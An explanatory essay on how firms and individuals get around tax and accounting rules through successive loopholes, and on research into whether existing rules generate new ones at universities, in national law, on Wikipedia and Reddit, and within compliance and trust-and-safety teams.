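British employers pay National Insurance contributions, a tax on wages. The 1985 Budget abolished the earnings limit above which they had owed no contributions, and more employers then began paying staff through trust funds to escape the tax, according to John Major Archive's *Mr Major's Written Parliamentary Answer on National Insurance Contributions* (1987). Without the limit, employers could save money by paying large bonuses in untaxed forms. At the later rate of 10.2%, they saved £10,200 on a £100,000 bonus.

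The government closed one route at a time. The Independent reported that the government began in 1988 with bonuses paid in gilts, which are British government bonds. By March 1993, a member of parliament was asking about bonuses paid in gold bullion and cocoa beans, according to Hansard (1993), the official record of Parliament.

| Year | What the government made taxable | What some employers used next |
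| --- | --- | --- |
| 1991 | Shares, unit trusts and other financial instruments | Gold bars |
| 1993 | Commodities that could be sold on a recognised exchange or the London bullion market | Diamonds and fine wine |
| 1994 | Gemstones, and alcoholic drink on which nobody had paid UK duty | Antiques |
| 1995 | Any asset for which trading arrangements existed | Schemes using shares and share options |
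| 1998 | Any asset readily convertible into cash | More complex arrangements |

Employers used each new definition to find a form of payment it did not cover. The 1993 rule covered gold because people traded it on an exchange, but it did not cover fine wine, which an employee could turn into cash just as quickly. Employers stored the wine abroad, where it incurred no British VAT or duty, and gave the employee a sale contract. The proceeds went straight into the employee's bank account. The 1994 rule described this wine precisely, and some companies then paid in antiques, according to The Independent's *Loophole could mean more bonuses in gold*. Hansard (1997) records that the rules also had to cover vouchers for gold or gems and, by 1995, vouchers that people could trade in their own right.

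Officials put the loss from wine and jewels at £50 million a year. They also thought avoidance schemes might account for over half of the £500 million that big City firms had paid in bonuses. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a £50 million loss at 10.2% implies about £490 million of disguised pay. Either the schemes had spread well beyond those firms or the estimates were rough. Ministers later expected the 1994 measures to save about £75 million in contributions and end the deferral of about £300 million in income tax, according to Hansard's *Bonus payments*.

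The 1995 and 1998 rules were better designed than the earlier ones because they covered what made an asset useful for avoidance, namely that staff could sell it. Employers can always find another valuable object to use as a bonus, but staff don't want one they can't sell. But the government told Parliament in December 2004 that employers were still devising new schemes, despite extensive reforms the year before (Hansard 2004).

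### Fast firms and slow regulators

The economist Edward Kane called this process the *regulatory dialectic*. Regulators impose a burden, firms find a way around it, and regulators respond with a new rule, which firms then try to get around. *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (Kane 1981) attributes what happened to American banking in the 1960s and 1970s to bank managers adapting faster than the agencies supervising them. Faster change in technology and markets widened the gap by speeding up the banks' responses and slowing down the regulators'.

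Suppose firms need six months to design a product that escapes a new rule, and the regulator needs two years to ban it. Firms can then use a loophole for 24 months out of every 30, or 80% of the time, and the regulator writes four new rules a decade. If the regulator halves its response time to one year, firms can use a loophole 67% of the time, but the regulator writes almost seven rules a decade. A quicker regulator collects more tax but ends up with a longer rulebook, unless the shorter life of each loophole discourages firms from looking for the next one.

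The cycle was slower in American tax law than in the British case. An investor who owns shares that have risen in value can borrow identical shares and sell those instead. Any later gain on the investor's own shares cancels the loss on the borrowed ones. The investor then has cash and no risk from the shares, but until 1997 the law did not count this as a sale. The cosmetics heir Ronald Lauder used this technique in the 1990s to avoid as much as $95 million in capital gains tax, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn alumnus Ronald Lauder used tax loopholes* (2011).

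In 1997 Congress decided to treat such a deal as a sale if it transferred "substantially all" of the investor's risk of loss and chance of gain. Gentry and Schizer's *Frictions and Tax-Motivated Hedging* (2003) describes how investors responded by keeping a little of both. The owner of a $100 share could arrange to bear losses only down to $95 and keep gains only up to $115. In 2003 the government indicated that keeping exposure to a band worth 25% of the share's value was enough to avoid the tax, so investors could design contracts to meet that threshold. The 1997 law had called for clarifying regulations, but officials had still not issued them 20 years later, according to *When the IRS Prefers Not to*. CFA Institute's *Prepaid Variable Forwards* (2012) reported that Lauder later used one of the newer contracts on $72 million of stock.

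Delay can also make a loophole permanent, so that avoidance produces no new rule. The US government insures bank deposits only up to a limit for each depositor at each bank, now $250,000. Kane (2013), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, describes a service that insures up to $50 million by splitting a large deposit among many banks. More than 3,000 institutions had joined. Kane compares this to squatters' rights, because officials are reluctant to take away something that so many people use.

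*The Long and Short of U.S. Bank Regulations* (Mahmood, 2024) found the cycles that Kane's theory predicts in an index of 50 American banking laws, built from over 6,000 newspaper articles. But banking crises were the best predictor of new regulation, which fits the blame explanation at least as well as Kane's. Mahmood did not measure avoidance, and most loophole-closing happens in technical regulations that newspapers ignore. Avoidance may also have helped cause some of the crises, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

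### Why more detail can help the avoider

*Creative compliance* means obeying the letter of a rule to defeat its purpose. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan interviewed lawyers, accountants and regulators about how it works in company accounting. In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), McBarnet says a creative lawyer looks for gaps, exemptions and precise definitions. A longer rule may have fewer gaps, but it usually has more exemptions and definitions.

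When the British government proposed to tax heating fuel, some universities used an exemption for hot water. A student residence sold its boilers, which stayed in the basement, to a separate company. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax on it as a business, and sold the residence hot water.

Companies hid debt by exploiting the legal definition of a subsidiary. Under British law in 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled who sat on its board. A had to include its subsidiaries' debts in its own accounts. To avoid this, A would take half of B's shares and give its bank the other half. Each would appoint half of the directors, but A's directors got two votes each and the bank's got one. A controlled every decision without meeting either test, so B's debts stayed out of A's accounts.

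Parliament replaced the tests in 1989 with a broader one based on whether A actually exercised control, and deliberately left the term undefined. This vaguer test ruled out the voting trick, but companies responded with joint ventures split exactly in half and argued that neither owner controlled them.

Creative compliance also carries less risk than breaking the law. If a court rejects the scheme, the company pays what it would have owed anyway, perhaps with interest and legal fees, but it can usually avoid an accusation of fraud because it could argue that it was complying. McBarnet concludes that changing the law won't be enough unless people also stop looking for ways around it. That is probably right but hard to act on, because a company that respects the purpose of a tax will pay more than a competitor that doesn't.

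### Acting on purpose

The usual proposal is to back up detailed rules with a broad standard. A *general anti-avoidance rule* lets officials or courts cancel a tax advantage if someone arranged a transaction mainly to get it, even if the transaction meets every specific rule.

The law professor David Weisbach argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that general anti-abuse rules should make tax law simpler. Any detailed code will treat some transactions wrongly, but this does little harm while they are rare, so lawmakers can leave them out. If courts apply the wording literally, however, advisers will look for these mistakes and sell transactions that exploit them to thousands of clients. These transactions then become common, and lawmakers have to write rules for them. If officials can cancel the advantage under a general rule, advisers have nothing to sell and the code can stay short.

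The Australian scholar John Braithwaite argued that broad principles can be more certain than rules. He thought that precise rules work best for simple, stable activities with little money at stake. In complex and fast-changing fields such as corporate tax, advisers can combine hundreds of rules in ways that nobody predicted, which makes it uncertain how the rules will apply. He proposed making the principle binding and using the detailed rules to illustrate it.

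Critics reply that taxpayers need to know what they owe before they act. A vague test also gives officials discretion over whom to pursue. In Australia, a taxpayer who disputes an official's finding of avoidance has to prove it wrong, which *The burden of proof in taxation disputes* criticizes as a threat to certainty and fair procedure. In *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, Levmore points out that the anti-avoidance rules in Weisbach's argument work in only one direction. Officials can use them against someone who exploits the wording of a tax law, but they give no relief to a taxpayer whom the wording treats too harshly.

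These objections often turn the principle back into rules. British accounting regulators took nine years and four drafts to write a standard requiring companies to report the substance of their transactions. Companies demanded guidance, and the regulators added detailed examples, which some accountants then treated as new rules. Court decisions can have the same effect. In the leading British tax avoidance case, *Ramsay*, the judges remarked that the whole chain of transactions was over by lunchtime and had no business purpose. Advisers designed later schemes to last longer and recorded a business purpose in the minutes.

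Officials may also hesitate to use a broad power. The panel that enforced British accounting standards could require accounts to give a "true and fair view" even if they met every specific rule. By 2001, a decade after its creation, the panel had never used this power against creative compliance. McBarnet suggests that regulators feared losing in court, which would have shown companies how weak the power was.

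There is little direct evidence on whether general anti-avoidance rules have slowed the growth of detailed ones. Loutinsky (2021), in *Gladwellian Taxation*, reports that governments often have to rewrite the general rules too, and traces four versions of Canada's. Comparing how fast tax codes grew before and after countries adopted a general rule might not settle the question. Governments tend to adopt one when avoidance is already rising, so the detailed rules might keep growing even if the general rule was working.

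### When the race stops

Avoidance should stop when the next way around a rule costs more than it saves. Britain's 1994 rule covered only wine on which nobody had paid duty, so an employer could have switched to wine from an ordinary British shop. But the 17.5% VAT normally charged on that wine would have been more than the 10.2% contribution the employer saved.

Schizer (2001), in *Frictions as a constraint on tax planning*, argues that the success of a narrow reform often depends on "frictions", meaning constraints outside the tax law, such as fees and accounting rules. Gentry and Schizer measured some of these frictions in 61 public deals worth $24 billion between 1993 and 2001. In each deal, an owner of valuable shares raised cash by selling investors a security tied to those shares. In the two days before the owner issued the security, the share price fell by an average of 3.3% relative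 to the price predicted from the market's movements.

For a company holding shares worth $100 each, that costs about $3.30 a share. If the company bought them for $20, selling them at a tax rate of 35% would cost $28 a share in tax. Delaying that tax for five years at 5% interest is worth about $6, which is more than the deal costs before bank fees. If it bought them for $70, the delay is worth only about $2.30, so selling outright is better. The $3.30 somewhat overstates the deal's extra cost, because an ordinary sale of many shares can also push the price down.

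Obstacles to one method matter less when an easier alternative is available. Private deals with a bank avoid the public announcement, and the media company Liberty used them for $9.2 billion of its shares, compared with $3.2 billion through public deals.

A government can also make avoidance unprofitable by cancelling the savings afterwards. Accountancy Age's *Government introduces NICs avoidance bill* (2005) reported that a 2005 British bill would let the Treasury backdate new National Insurance rules to a ministerial warning of December 2004. The bill also required disclosure of schemes, so that officials would find out about them sooner. Suppose an adviser charges £2,000 for a scheme that saves an employer £10,200. The scheme stops being worthwhile once the employer thinks there is more than about an 80% chance that the government will cancel the saving. With backdating, officials don't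 have to predict the next scheme, but employers have to act without knowing exactly what the law will be.

Sometimes lawmakers do best to leave a tax avoidance scheme alone. Brennan and Schizer (2024), in *Transaction-Specific Tax Reform in Three Steps*, argue that lawmakers should first ask how much harm a scheme does and whether they can ban it without catching innocent transactions. Narrow fixes often complicate the law and trap people without good advisers, while those with good advisers adjust their plans. In principle, lawmakers could instead remove the legal distinction that a scheme exploits, for instance by taxing investors every year on the rise in their shares' value, whether or not they sell. Nobody would then gain by disguising a sale, but such reforms are hard to pass and administer.

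Avoiding a rule on an online platform can take almost no effort. Users who know that a filter looks for certain words can change the spelling or put the words in a picture, much as people who misuse AI models may rephrase a request. If moderators ban each variant separately, their list can keep growing, because users can invent another in a few seconds. Banning a meaning, however someone expresses it, keeps the written rule short. But moderators then have to judge what each post means, and they will sometimes remove a joke, a quotation or a news report by mistake.

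## Whether existing rules produce more rules

A moderator who bans posts for what they mean, instead of banning a list of words, may soon need rules about who judges a doubtful post, how a user can appeal and how long a suspension lasts. No minister or lobbyist has to ask for these rules, because the ban won't work well without them. But existing rules can also make new ones unnecessary. A library whose borrowers must pay for anything they damage doesn't need a new rule about damage when it starts lending tablets.

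The sociologist Max Weber expected rules to multiply. According to Van Hal's master's thesis, *Investigating drivers of the EU rule stock*, Weber reasoned that each rule a modern bureaucracy adopts needs further formal procedures before officials can apply it efficiently. He compared the result to an iron cage slowly closing around society, and later scholars shortened the idea to "rules breed rules". Weber also called the power of a fully bureaucratic administration "practically indestructible", as quoted in Osadchiy's *The Dynamics of Formal Organization* (2011).

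### Rules as a population

To test Weber's expectation, researchers treat rules as a population. They record when an organization adopts, revises or repeals each rule, calling adoptions births and repeals deaths. They then estimate *density dependence*, the effect of the number of existing rules on the rate at which new ones appear.

The method comes from research on organizations. In *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, Hannan and Freeman (1987) found a curved relationship between the number of existing American labor unions and the founding of new ones between 1836 and 1985. In their theory, the first few unions make unions seem normal, which helps the founders of new ones, but later unions must compete for members.

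A simple model for rules is

λ = exp(α + βN + controls)

where λ is the expected number of new rules a year and N is the number of existing rules. The constant α sets the starting rate, and the controls stand for other influences, such as student numbers at a university. If β is positive, rules breed rules. If it is negative, existing rules use up the problems that would have prompted new ones.

The table gives an invented example of an organization that writes 20 rules a year when it has none and repeals 1% of its rules each year.

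| Existing rules | New rules a year, β = +0.001 | β = 0 | β = −0.001 | Repealed each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 500 | 33 | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 54 | 20 | 7 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 148 | 20 | 3 | 20 |

The stock of rules grows until it reaches about 850 with a β of −0.001 and 2,000 with a β of zero. With a β of +0.001, it never stops growing. All three versions of the organization gain rules for decades, so a growing stock doesn't show that existing rules produce more rules. To show that, we have to know whether the stock changes the number of rule births.

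It is hard to tell from one organization whether existing rules produce more rules, because its stock of rules usually rises year after year along with its budget, its staff and the number of outside laws it must obey. If the model leaves out one of these influences, the estimated effect of existing rules (β) will include part of the omitted influence's effect.

### A century of rules at Stanford

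Schulz (1998) applied the method to a large American research university and found that it produced new rules more slowly as its stock of rules grew. He attributes this to organizational learning. Once a university has a rule on late coursework, staff can apply it to each late essay instead of sending the case to a committee as a new problem, so the committee has less reason to write another rule.

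Schulz, James March and Xueguang Zhou extended this work in their book *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), which follows Stanford University's written rules from 1891 to 1987. According to Dobbin's (2001) review, they recorded when Stanford adopted, revised and revoked every formal academic and administrative rule. They too found that Stanford created fewer new rules when it already had more. But the article and the book probably rely on the same archive, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

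Stanford's stock of rules grew because births outnumbered deaths, but it did not grow exponentially. Vakkuri (2002), in *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto*, a Finnish review of the book, adds that removing old rules made room for new ones. A negative β implies the same. In the invented example, cutting the stock from 1,000 rules to 500 would raise births from 7 a year to 12, so anyone who repeals many rules can expect some of them to come back in another form.

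Stanford grew from about 500 students to more than 12,000, but Vakkuri reports no direct link between its size and the number of its rules. The book suggests that earlier researchers may have confused the effects of size and history, since large organizations are often old. However, rising student numbers, new departments and more outside regulation were all associated with new administrative rules. Perhaps growth creates unfamiliar problems, while a large university that has stopped growing already has rules for most of what happens there.

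Existing rules also affected each other. Dobbin describes a contagion effect, in which new rules led to changes in related ones, and a competition effect, in which rule-making in one area took attention away from others. In Vakkuri's example of contagion, a university that changes how it allocates money will probably have to change its cost accounting rules too. So a rule can lead to a lot of work on other rules without increasing their number.

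Dobbin's main reservation is that the book contains little discussion of historical period. For instance, Stanford changed its rules more readily as it aged, which might reflect what its staff had learned or the growing legalism of twentieth-century America. Researchers would need similar records from other universities to tell these explanations apart, and Dobbin doubts that many would volunteer to collect them.

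### Growth through revision

In *Weber and legal rule evolution*, Jennings, Schulz and colleagues (2005) looked for evidence of Weber's "iron cage" in law by examining every section of a regional water law over 90 years. The number of sections and the amount of text declined overall. The law grew gradually, shrank rapidly and then began growing again. Most of the growth came from revisions to existing sections rather than from new ones.

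Weber had anticipated some of the causes of growth, namely court interpretations, changes in the governing party and shocks such as war. But he had not anticipated that the law would end up smaller and tighter. This is one law, and some of what disappeared from it may have moved into other statutes or regulations, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that legal rules can only accumulate.

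*Changing national rules* (2008), a study of Dutch higher-education rules, describes revision as the most common event in a rule's life. Osadchiy cites a German bank that made 655 changes to its 246 personnel rules in 18 years, an average of about one change per rule every seven years.

Researchers who ask whether rules produce more rules sometimes mean different things. Van Hal lists both the Stanford book and the water-law study among works that support the idea, although Stanford created fewer new rules as its stock of rules rose, and the water law shrank. Some studies estimate β, while others plot the stock and look for a steady rise. As the invented example shows, the stock can rise steadily whether β is positive, negative or zero.

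### Rules from the level above

Research on national governments supports Weber more than the research on Stanford does. *Ecology of national rule birth* (van Witteloostuijn and de Jong, 2010) modelled the creation of Dutch higher-education rules between 1960 and 2004 as the joint result of existing rules, the rule-makers and the institutions they worked in. In the 2008 study of revisions, the rule population had the most robust effects, followed by characteristics of the minister, such as age and time in office, and then features of the cabinet, such as turnover.

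Politics also mattered in Denmark. For *How Politics Shapes the Growth of Rules*, Jakobsen and Mortensen (2015) collected all Danish laws and administrative rules from 1989 to 2011 and sorted them into 20 policy areas. This lets a researcher compare areas within the same year, which is impossible with data from one university. They concluded that "rules breed rules" explanations should be combined with party ideology and changes in the political agenda. The effects of these political factors on laws were indistinguishable from their effects on administrative rules, which is surprising if civil servants write administrative rules largely out of politicians' sight.

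A rule can also lead to others at a lower level. Suppose a European law requires gas companies to report leaks. The Dutch parliament passes a law to put this into effect, a ministry sets the deadline for reports, and each company writes a procedure for the engineer who finds a leak. With ten companies, the European law leads to 12 other rules, but no company's own rules caused any of them.

*Do rules breed rules?* (Kaufmann and van Witteloostuijn, 2018) studied this process at Gasunie, a heavily regulated Dutch gas transport company. Archives showed that the stock of rules had risen substantially at every level, from European law down to the company. Interviewees supported the view that policymakers at several levels were jointly responsible for the excess. The archives alone don't show that rules at one level produced rules at the next, because a shared cause, such as the opening of energy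 markets, could have increased rules at every level. The interviews provide some evidence for that link, but people who work at a regulated company have a reason to blame regulators.

Rules from outside a country can also replace some domestic rules while adding to others. In *European and national rules as potential red tape drivers* (2012), Kaufmann and van Witteloostuijn examined Dutch competition law from 1962 to 2010. They found that European rules were weak substitutes for Dutch acts of parliament but complements to the more detailed Dutch rules below them, leaving parliament with slightly less to do and the officials who wrote detailed rules with more.

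*The Ecology of EU Competition Law* (2012) found that the stock of European competition rules had grown more than outside causes could explain. It attributes the rest of the growth to a dynamic inside the rule system. That may be right, but the unexplained growth could also come from an outside cause that nobody measured.

### Wikipedia and Reddit

The rulebooks of Wikipedia and of Reddit's communities grew even though volunteers wrote most of the rules, without a legislature and with almost no old law to build on.

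*The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network* (Heaberlin and DeDeo, 2016) traced 1,976 pages about how editors of the English Wikipedia should behave. Only 169 were official policies or guidelines. Most of the rest were essays, in which editors give advice or explain how they understand a policy. Over half of the official pages existed by May 2005, when Wikipedia had less than a fifth as many active editors as at its peak in March 2007. Over 80% existed by that peak. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide for researchers who study Wikipedia's neutrality, also describes the policies as having stabilized.

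This looks like the Stanford pattern, in which fewer new rules appeared as existing ones accumulated. The slowdown also coincided with the start of a long decline in the number of editors, so perhaps there were fewer people to write policies. But more than two-thirds of the unofficial pages, over 1,200, appeared after the peak, so the remaining editors clearly had time to write about rules. Some may have wanted new policies and failed to get agreement, since Heaberlin and DeDeo also counted 182 proposals that the community had rejected or was still discussing.

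Whether Wikipedia's rules produced more rules therefore depends on whether we count commentary. The number of official rules levelled off, while commentary on them kept growing. That commentary may affect editors much as official rules do, since an editor can lose an argument because someone cites an essay.

Volunteer moderators write the rules for each Reddit community, or subreddit. In *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026) used archived pages to follow 2,281 of these communities from 2011 to 2023. They sorted the rulebooks into seven types, from minimal to strict. Communities moved to a heavier type 1,160 times and to a lighter one 796 times. Newer communities also started with more rules. In the early years, between 37% and 51% of communities had a minimal rulebook when the archive first recorded one, but that share later fell sharply.

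The evidence supports a moderate drift toward more rules, so Van Koevering and colleagues' term "irreversible bureaucratization" is too strong. About 41% of the moves were toward lighter regulation, and 504 times a community's rulebook disappeared altogether. When moderators rewrote most of a rulebook, they ended up with more rules only 52% of the time. A language model labelled the rules and agreed with the majority of human coders 67% of the time, so some recorded moves in both directions probably never happened.

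In the Reddit study, larger communities were more likely to adopt every kind of rule examined, but at Stanford size had no direct effect. The results may differ because the Reddit study compares thousands of communities of vastly different sizes, while the Stanford study follows one university, whose size and age rose together. The Reddit study also didn't test how the number of rules a community already had affected whether it added another, so it provides no estimate of β.

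The study does show rules spreading between communities. Communities that shared moderators were more likely to adopt each other's rules against off-topic posts, and those with similar subjects copied each other's basic rules. If a moderator brings a rule from an old community to a new one, the new community gets the rule before it has the problem the rule addresses. Stanford's learning process would then operate too late to prevent the rule's adoption.

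Moderators may also add rules because doing so works for a while. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025), an analysis of 67,545 rules in 5,225 communities, found that members thought better of how moderators ran their community immediately after a rule was added, but the improvement wore off after about six months. A moderator who noticed only the improvement might add another rule when it faded. Nobody has shown that moderators do this, but if they do, existing rules could lead to new ones without logically requiring them.

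### Why the results differ

The history of the Laws of Cricket can support both sides. *Three Centuries of the Laws of Cricket Reveal Core Principles* (Chia, Youn and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 44 editions published between 1752 and 2019. The text became 36 times longer over that period, doubling about every 52 years. When a rulebook grows this way, it gains more words each year as it gets longer, as Weber would expect.

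But people also played far more cricket. The number of words grew roughly as M^0.4, where M is the total number of matches played since 1877. Doubling M adds only about 32% to the text, and after a tenfold increase in M, each match adds about a quarter as many words as before. Chia and colleagues suggest that rule-makers respond to situations that the Laws don't cover, and that such situations become harder to find, which is also Schulz's explanation. If a model of cricket left out the number of matches, existing rules would appear to produce more rules, but including it would reverse that result.

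Few researchers have a measure as good as a count of matches. To study national law, they would need to know how many new problems reached the government each year, and nobody records that. An unmeasured rise in problems would push the estimate of β up, which is a reason to trust the negative result from Stanford more than positive results from governments.

Rule counts and text length can also show opposite trends. The number of top-level Laws in cricket rose to about 55, stayed there for half a century and then fell in two steps between 1939 and 1980, while the text kept getting longer. Van Hal found that the number of acts the European Union adopts each year has fallen, while the number of sentences in them that impose an obligation has risen. On Reddit, rewritten rulebooks lost an average of 1.3 rules in 2018, the year of a major redesign, but communities became more likely to adopt broad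 rulebooks that covered subjects such as politics and voting. The Stanford result covers the number of new rules, not how much text Stanford added by revising old ones. The distinction between rule counts and text length also applies to revisions of AI behavior documents.

Cricket also offers some support for Weber's mechanism. The Laws didn't cite each other before 1835 and now do so constantly. Until the middle of the twentieth century, the Laws with the most important connections to others were mostly about how a batter gets out. Since then they have mostly concerned umpires, unfair play and fielders. On Reddit, rules about enforcement changed more often than any other kind. We would expect growth in these areas if rules on play caused the rules on officiating, but neither finding proves that they did.

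The remaining difference is exposure to outside rule-makers. For most of Stanford's history, its staff could settle most of its problems themselves, and its administrative rules changed markedly when federal law did. A company like Gasunie gets new obligations from above however complete its own manual is, so it keeps facing problems that its existing rules don't cover. But an outside rule-maker that also enforces its rules can make rules at lower levels unnecessary. In June 2020 Reddit removed many communities in a crackdown on hate speech, and during that period the remaining communities became less likely to copy each other's rules on hate speech and harassment. Van Koevering and colleagues think this was because Reddit had taken over enforcement.

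## Staff whose work is making and enforcing rules

Many organizations pay people, such as compliance officers, to make and enforce rules. These employees' jobs depend on there being rules, so they may want more rules than everyone else needs.

Officials who write rules have the opportunity to add many of them. The Affordable Care Act was 906 pages long when Congress passed it, and about 10,000 pages of regulations followed, according to Hinterleitner and colleagues. Somebody had to settle the details that Congress had left open, so the page count alone doesn't establish that officials wrote too much.

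### The budget-maximizing bureau

In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), Niskanen assumed that officials want the largest possible budget for their bureau because their pay, power and reputation rise with it. He thought this was a fair approximation even for public-spirited officials, who need money to make changes.

Suppose a city council pays a bureau to inspect restaurants. The council values Q inspections a week at aQ − bQ² dollars, so each extra inspection is worth less than the one before, and each costs c dollars. The value minus the cost is greatest at

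Q = (a − c) / 2b

The bureau offers the council a fixed number of inspections for a fixed budget, and the council can only take the offer or leave it. The council accepts as long as the inspections are worth at least what it pays, so the bureau can expand until their value only just covers their cost:

Q = (a − c) / b

This is twice the efficient number. With a = 100, b = 1 and c = 60, the council would do best with 20 inspections but gets 40.

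| Inspections | Value | Cost | Value minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $900 | $600 | $300 |
| 20 | $1,600 | $1,200 | $400 |
| 30 | $2,100 | $1,800 | $300 |
| 40 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

The bureau has to mislead the council to get this result. Friedman, who thinks the theory is mistaken, explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that the bureau must exaggerate the cost of any smaller output. Here it would have to claim that 20 inspections cost more than $1,600. That won't work if the council can check the bureau's costs or hire a rival.

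The bureau does twice the efficient number of inspections only if c is more than half of a. If an inspection costs $40, the efficient number is 30, but the bureau stops at 50 because the council wouldn't pay anything for a 51st. The bureau receives $2,500 for work it could do for $2,000. Niskanen expected it to waste the difference, since it gains nothing from finding out how cheaply it could work.

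The model so far explains why a bureau is too large, but not why it keeps growing. Suppose a food-poisoning scare raises a from 100 to 110, with c back at $60. The efficient number of inspections rises from 20 to 25, while the bureau's output rises twice as much, from 40 to 50. Officials therefore gain from publicizing dangers, and Niskanen expected them to spend a lot of time promoting their work.

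Firms usually bear most of the cost of a rule, unlike that of an inspection, so writing a rule does little for the agency's budget. An agency that wanted a bigger budget would prefer rules that need many staff, such as permits that officials must approve one by one, over rules that firms can follow without help. On this theory, rules and staff should grow together.

### Officials who want interesting work

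The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials care more about status and interesting work than about the size of their budgets. According to *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall* (Marsh, Smith and Richards, 2000), he expected them to hand routine work to other bodies and turn their own offices into small groups of policy advisers. He listed "organising legislation and regulations" among the work that senior British officials wanted to keep.

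Officials who write rules for another body to enforce could keep writing them while their own offices shrank. They would also have little reason to stop, because the other body would have to provide the inspectors.

Marsh and colleagues tested this account on the agencies that took over routine work from British ministries from 1988 onward. They interviewed 77 senior civil servants, 51 of them retired, and concluded that politicians had driven the reform. Senior civil servants ended up with more management work, not less, and some officials enjoyed it. The interviewees may have played down their own part, since British civil servants are supposed to carry out ministers' wishes. Marsh and colleagues also found that officials well below the top grades were the most involved in policy work. If so, a theory about the ambitions of senior officials may explain little about the people who draft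 most rules.

### What officials gain from growth

Niskanen's theory has done badly in tests. It implies that total spending should rise when a service becomes cheaper to provide. In the restaurant example, cutting the cost of an inspection from $60 to $54 raises the number of inspections from 40 to 46 and the budget from $2,400 to $2,484. *Budget maximizing governmental agencies* (1981) found no support for this kind of prediction in existing research on public services. Miller and Moe, in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, showed that budget-maximizing officials do not necessarily produce too much if the legislature can bargain with them.

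Officials may not want larger budgets. Government Executive (2002) reported on Julie Dolan's survey of senior US officials and the public, which covered 15 government programs. The officials wanted more spending than the public did on only two, the environment and foreign aid. Career officials at the health department wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research. The survey measured opinions, though, and an official who tells a researcher that the budget is large enough may still ask Congress for more. Officials who want less spending could also want more rules, which cost the government little.

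Law & Liberty's *The Problem of Bureaucracy*, a commentary critical of bureaucrats, accepts that an agency's growth may not raise its staff's salaries much, but argues that intrusive regulation improves their job prospects outside government because firms will pay for people who understand the rules. If this incentive matters, agencies whose staff often leave for the firms they regulate should write more complicated rules, whether or not their budgets grow.

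Some organizations may need new policies to justify their existence. Hinterleitner and colleagues think this applies especially to the European Union and international bodies, which have a weaker claim to an electoral mandate than national governments and so depend more on producing useful results.

### Compliance work in companies

The growth of compliance departments is easy to exaggerate, because it was much smaller across American business as a whole than at JPMorgan Chase. Jamie Dimon, the bank's head, told shareholders in 2014 that it would have added 13,000 employees to its regulatory, compliance and control work in three years.

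In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) identified 829 of the 19,636 job tasks in a government database as related to regulation. They used these to estimate how much of their time workers in each occupation spend on compliance. By this measure, even compliance officers spend only about 34% of their time directly on regulatory tasks. Trebbi and colleagues then combined the estimates with wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces.

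The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance between 2002 and 2014, or 3.33% on a broader definition that includes tax, according to NBER's *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation*. Nationally, the narrower measure rose from 1.49% to 1.59% over the period, and the broader one from 3.54% to just under 3.84%.

After inflation, spending on compliance grew by about 1% a year, roughly half as fast as the economy. The Code of Federal Regulations grew by about 3% a year between 1998 and 2019, according to Coupette and colleagues' word counts, so federal rules grew much faster than the compliance workforce. The wage figures don't separate work that the law requires from extra checks that the staff invented, so we can't tell from them what compliance staff did to their own companies' manuals.

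In the published version of their study, Trebbi and Zhang report that compliance takes the largest share of wages in firms with around 500 employees, where the share is about 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. Yet the largest firms rely most on compliance specialists. If specialists freely created work for themselves, we might expect the share to keep rising with firm size. It may fall in larger firms because they can spread the fixed cost of understanding a regulation over more employees, and this saving could also mask some unnecessary work.

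### Trust and safety teams

Trust and safety teams write and enforce the rules of online services. Facebook expanded its teams after the 2016 US election, when critics blamed it for letting Russian propaganda spread. In 2017 it promised to double the number of people working on safety and security from 10,000 to 20,000, and by 2021 it said it had 40,000, including contractors.

Other companies later made large cuts. X, formerly Twitter, told Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, that it had cut its trust and safety staff by a third worldwide since Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. According to the Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, the number of safety engineers fell by 80% and the number of moderators X employed directly fell by more than half. TikTok had 6,354 human moderators covering the EU in October 2024 and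 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Its EU audience was still growing, so a lack of posts to moderate does not explain the drop.

If these teams had been keeping the rulebooks long, the rulebooks should have shrunk after the cuts. Some did become more permissive, but a platform can loosen its rules by adding exceptions, which lengthens the rulebook. Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* links looser rules on hate speech and misinformation to demands from the Trump administration, not to staff cuts. According to Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports*, Meta moved hate speech into broader categories in its risk reports to the EU and Google referred less to misinformation, while X largely kept its earlier approach. X had made deep staff cuts, so its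 case doesn't suggest that losing staff leads a company to drop its rules.

Changes to rules can also leave staff with less work. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites a study by the organization Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut content moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 after changing its policies. If a company made such a change and then dismissed moderators, the number of rules and the number of staff would fall together, even if the staff had never influenced the rules.

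Researchers could compare archived rulebooks from before and after layoffs on the teams that make and enforce the rules, much as Van Koevering and colleagues compared Reddit communities' rules over time. The comparison would have to account for advertisers' demands on those teams.

### More policies without more capacity

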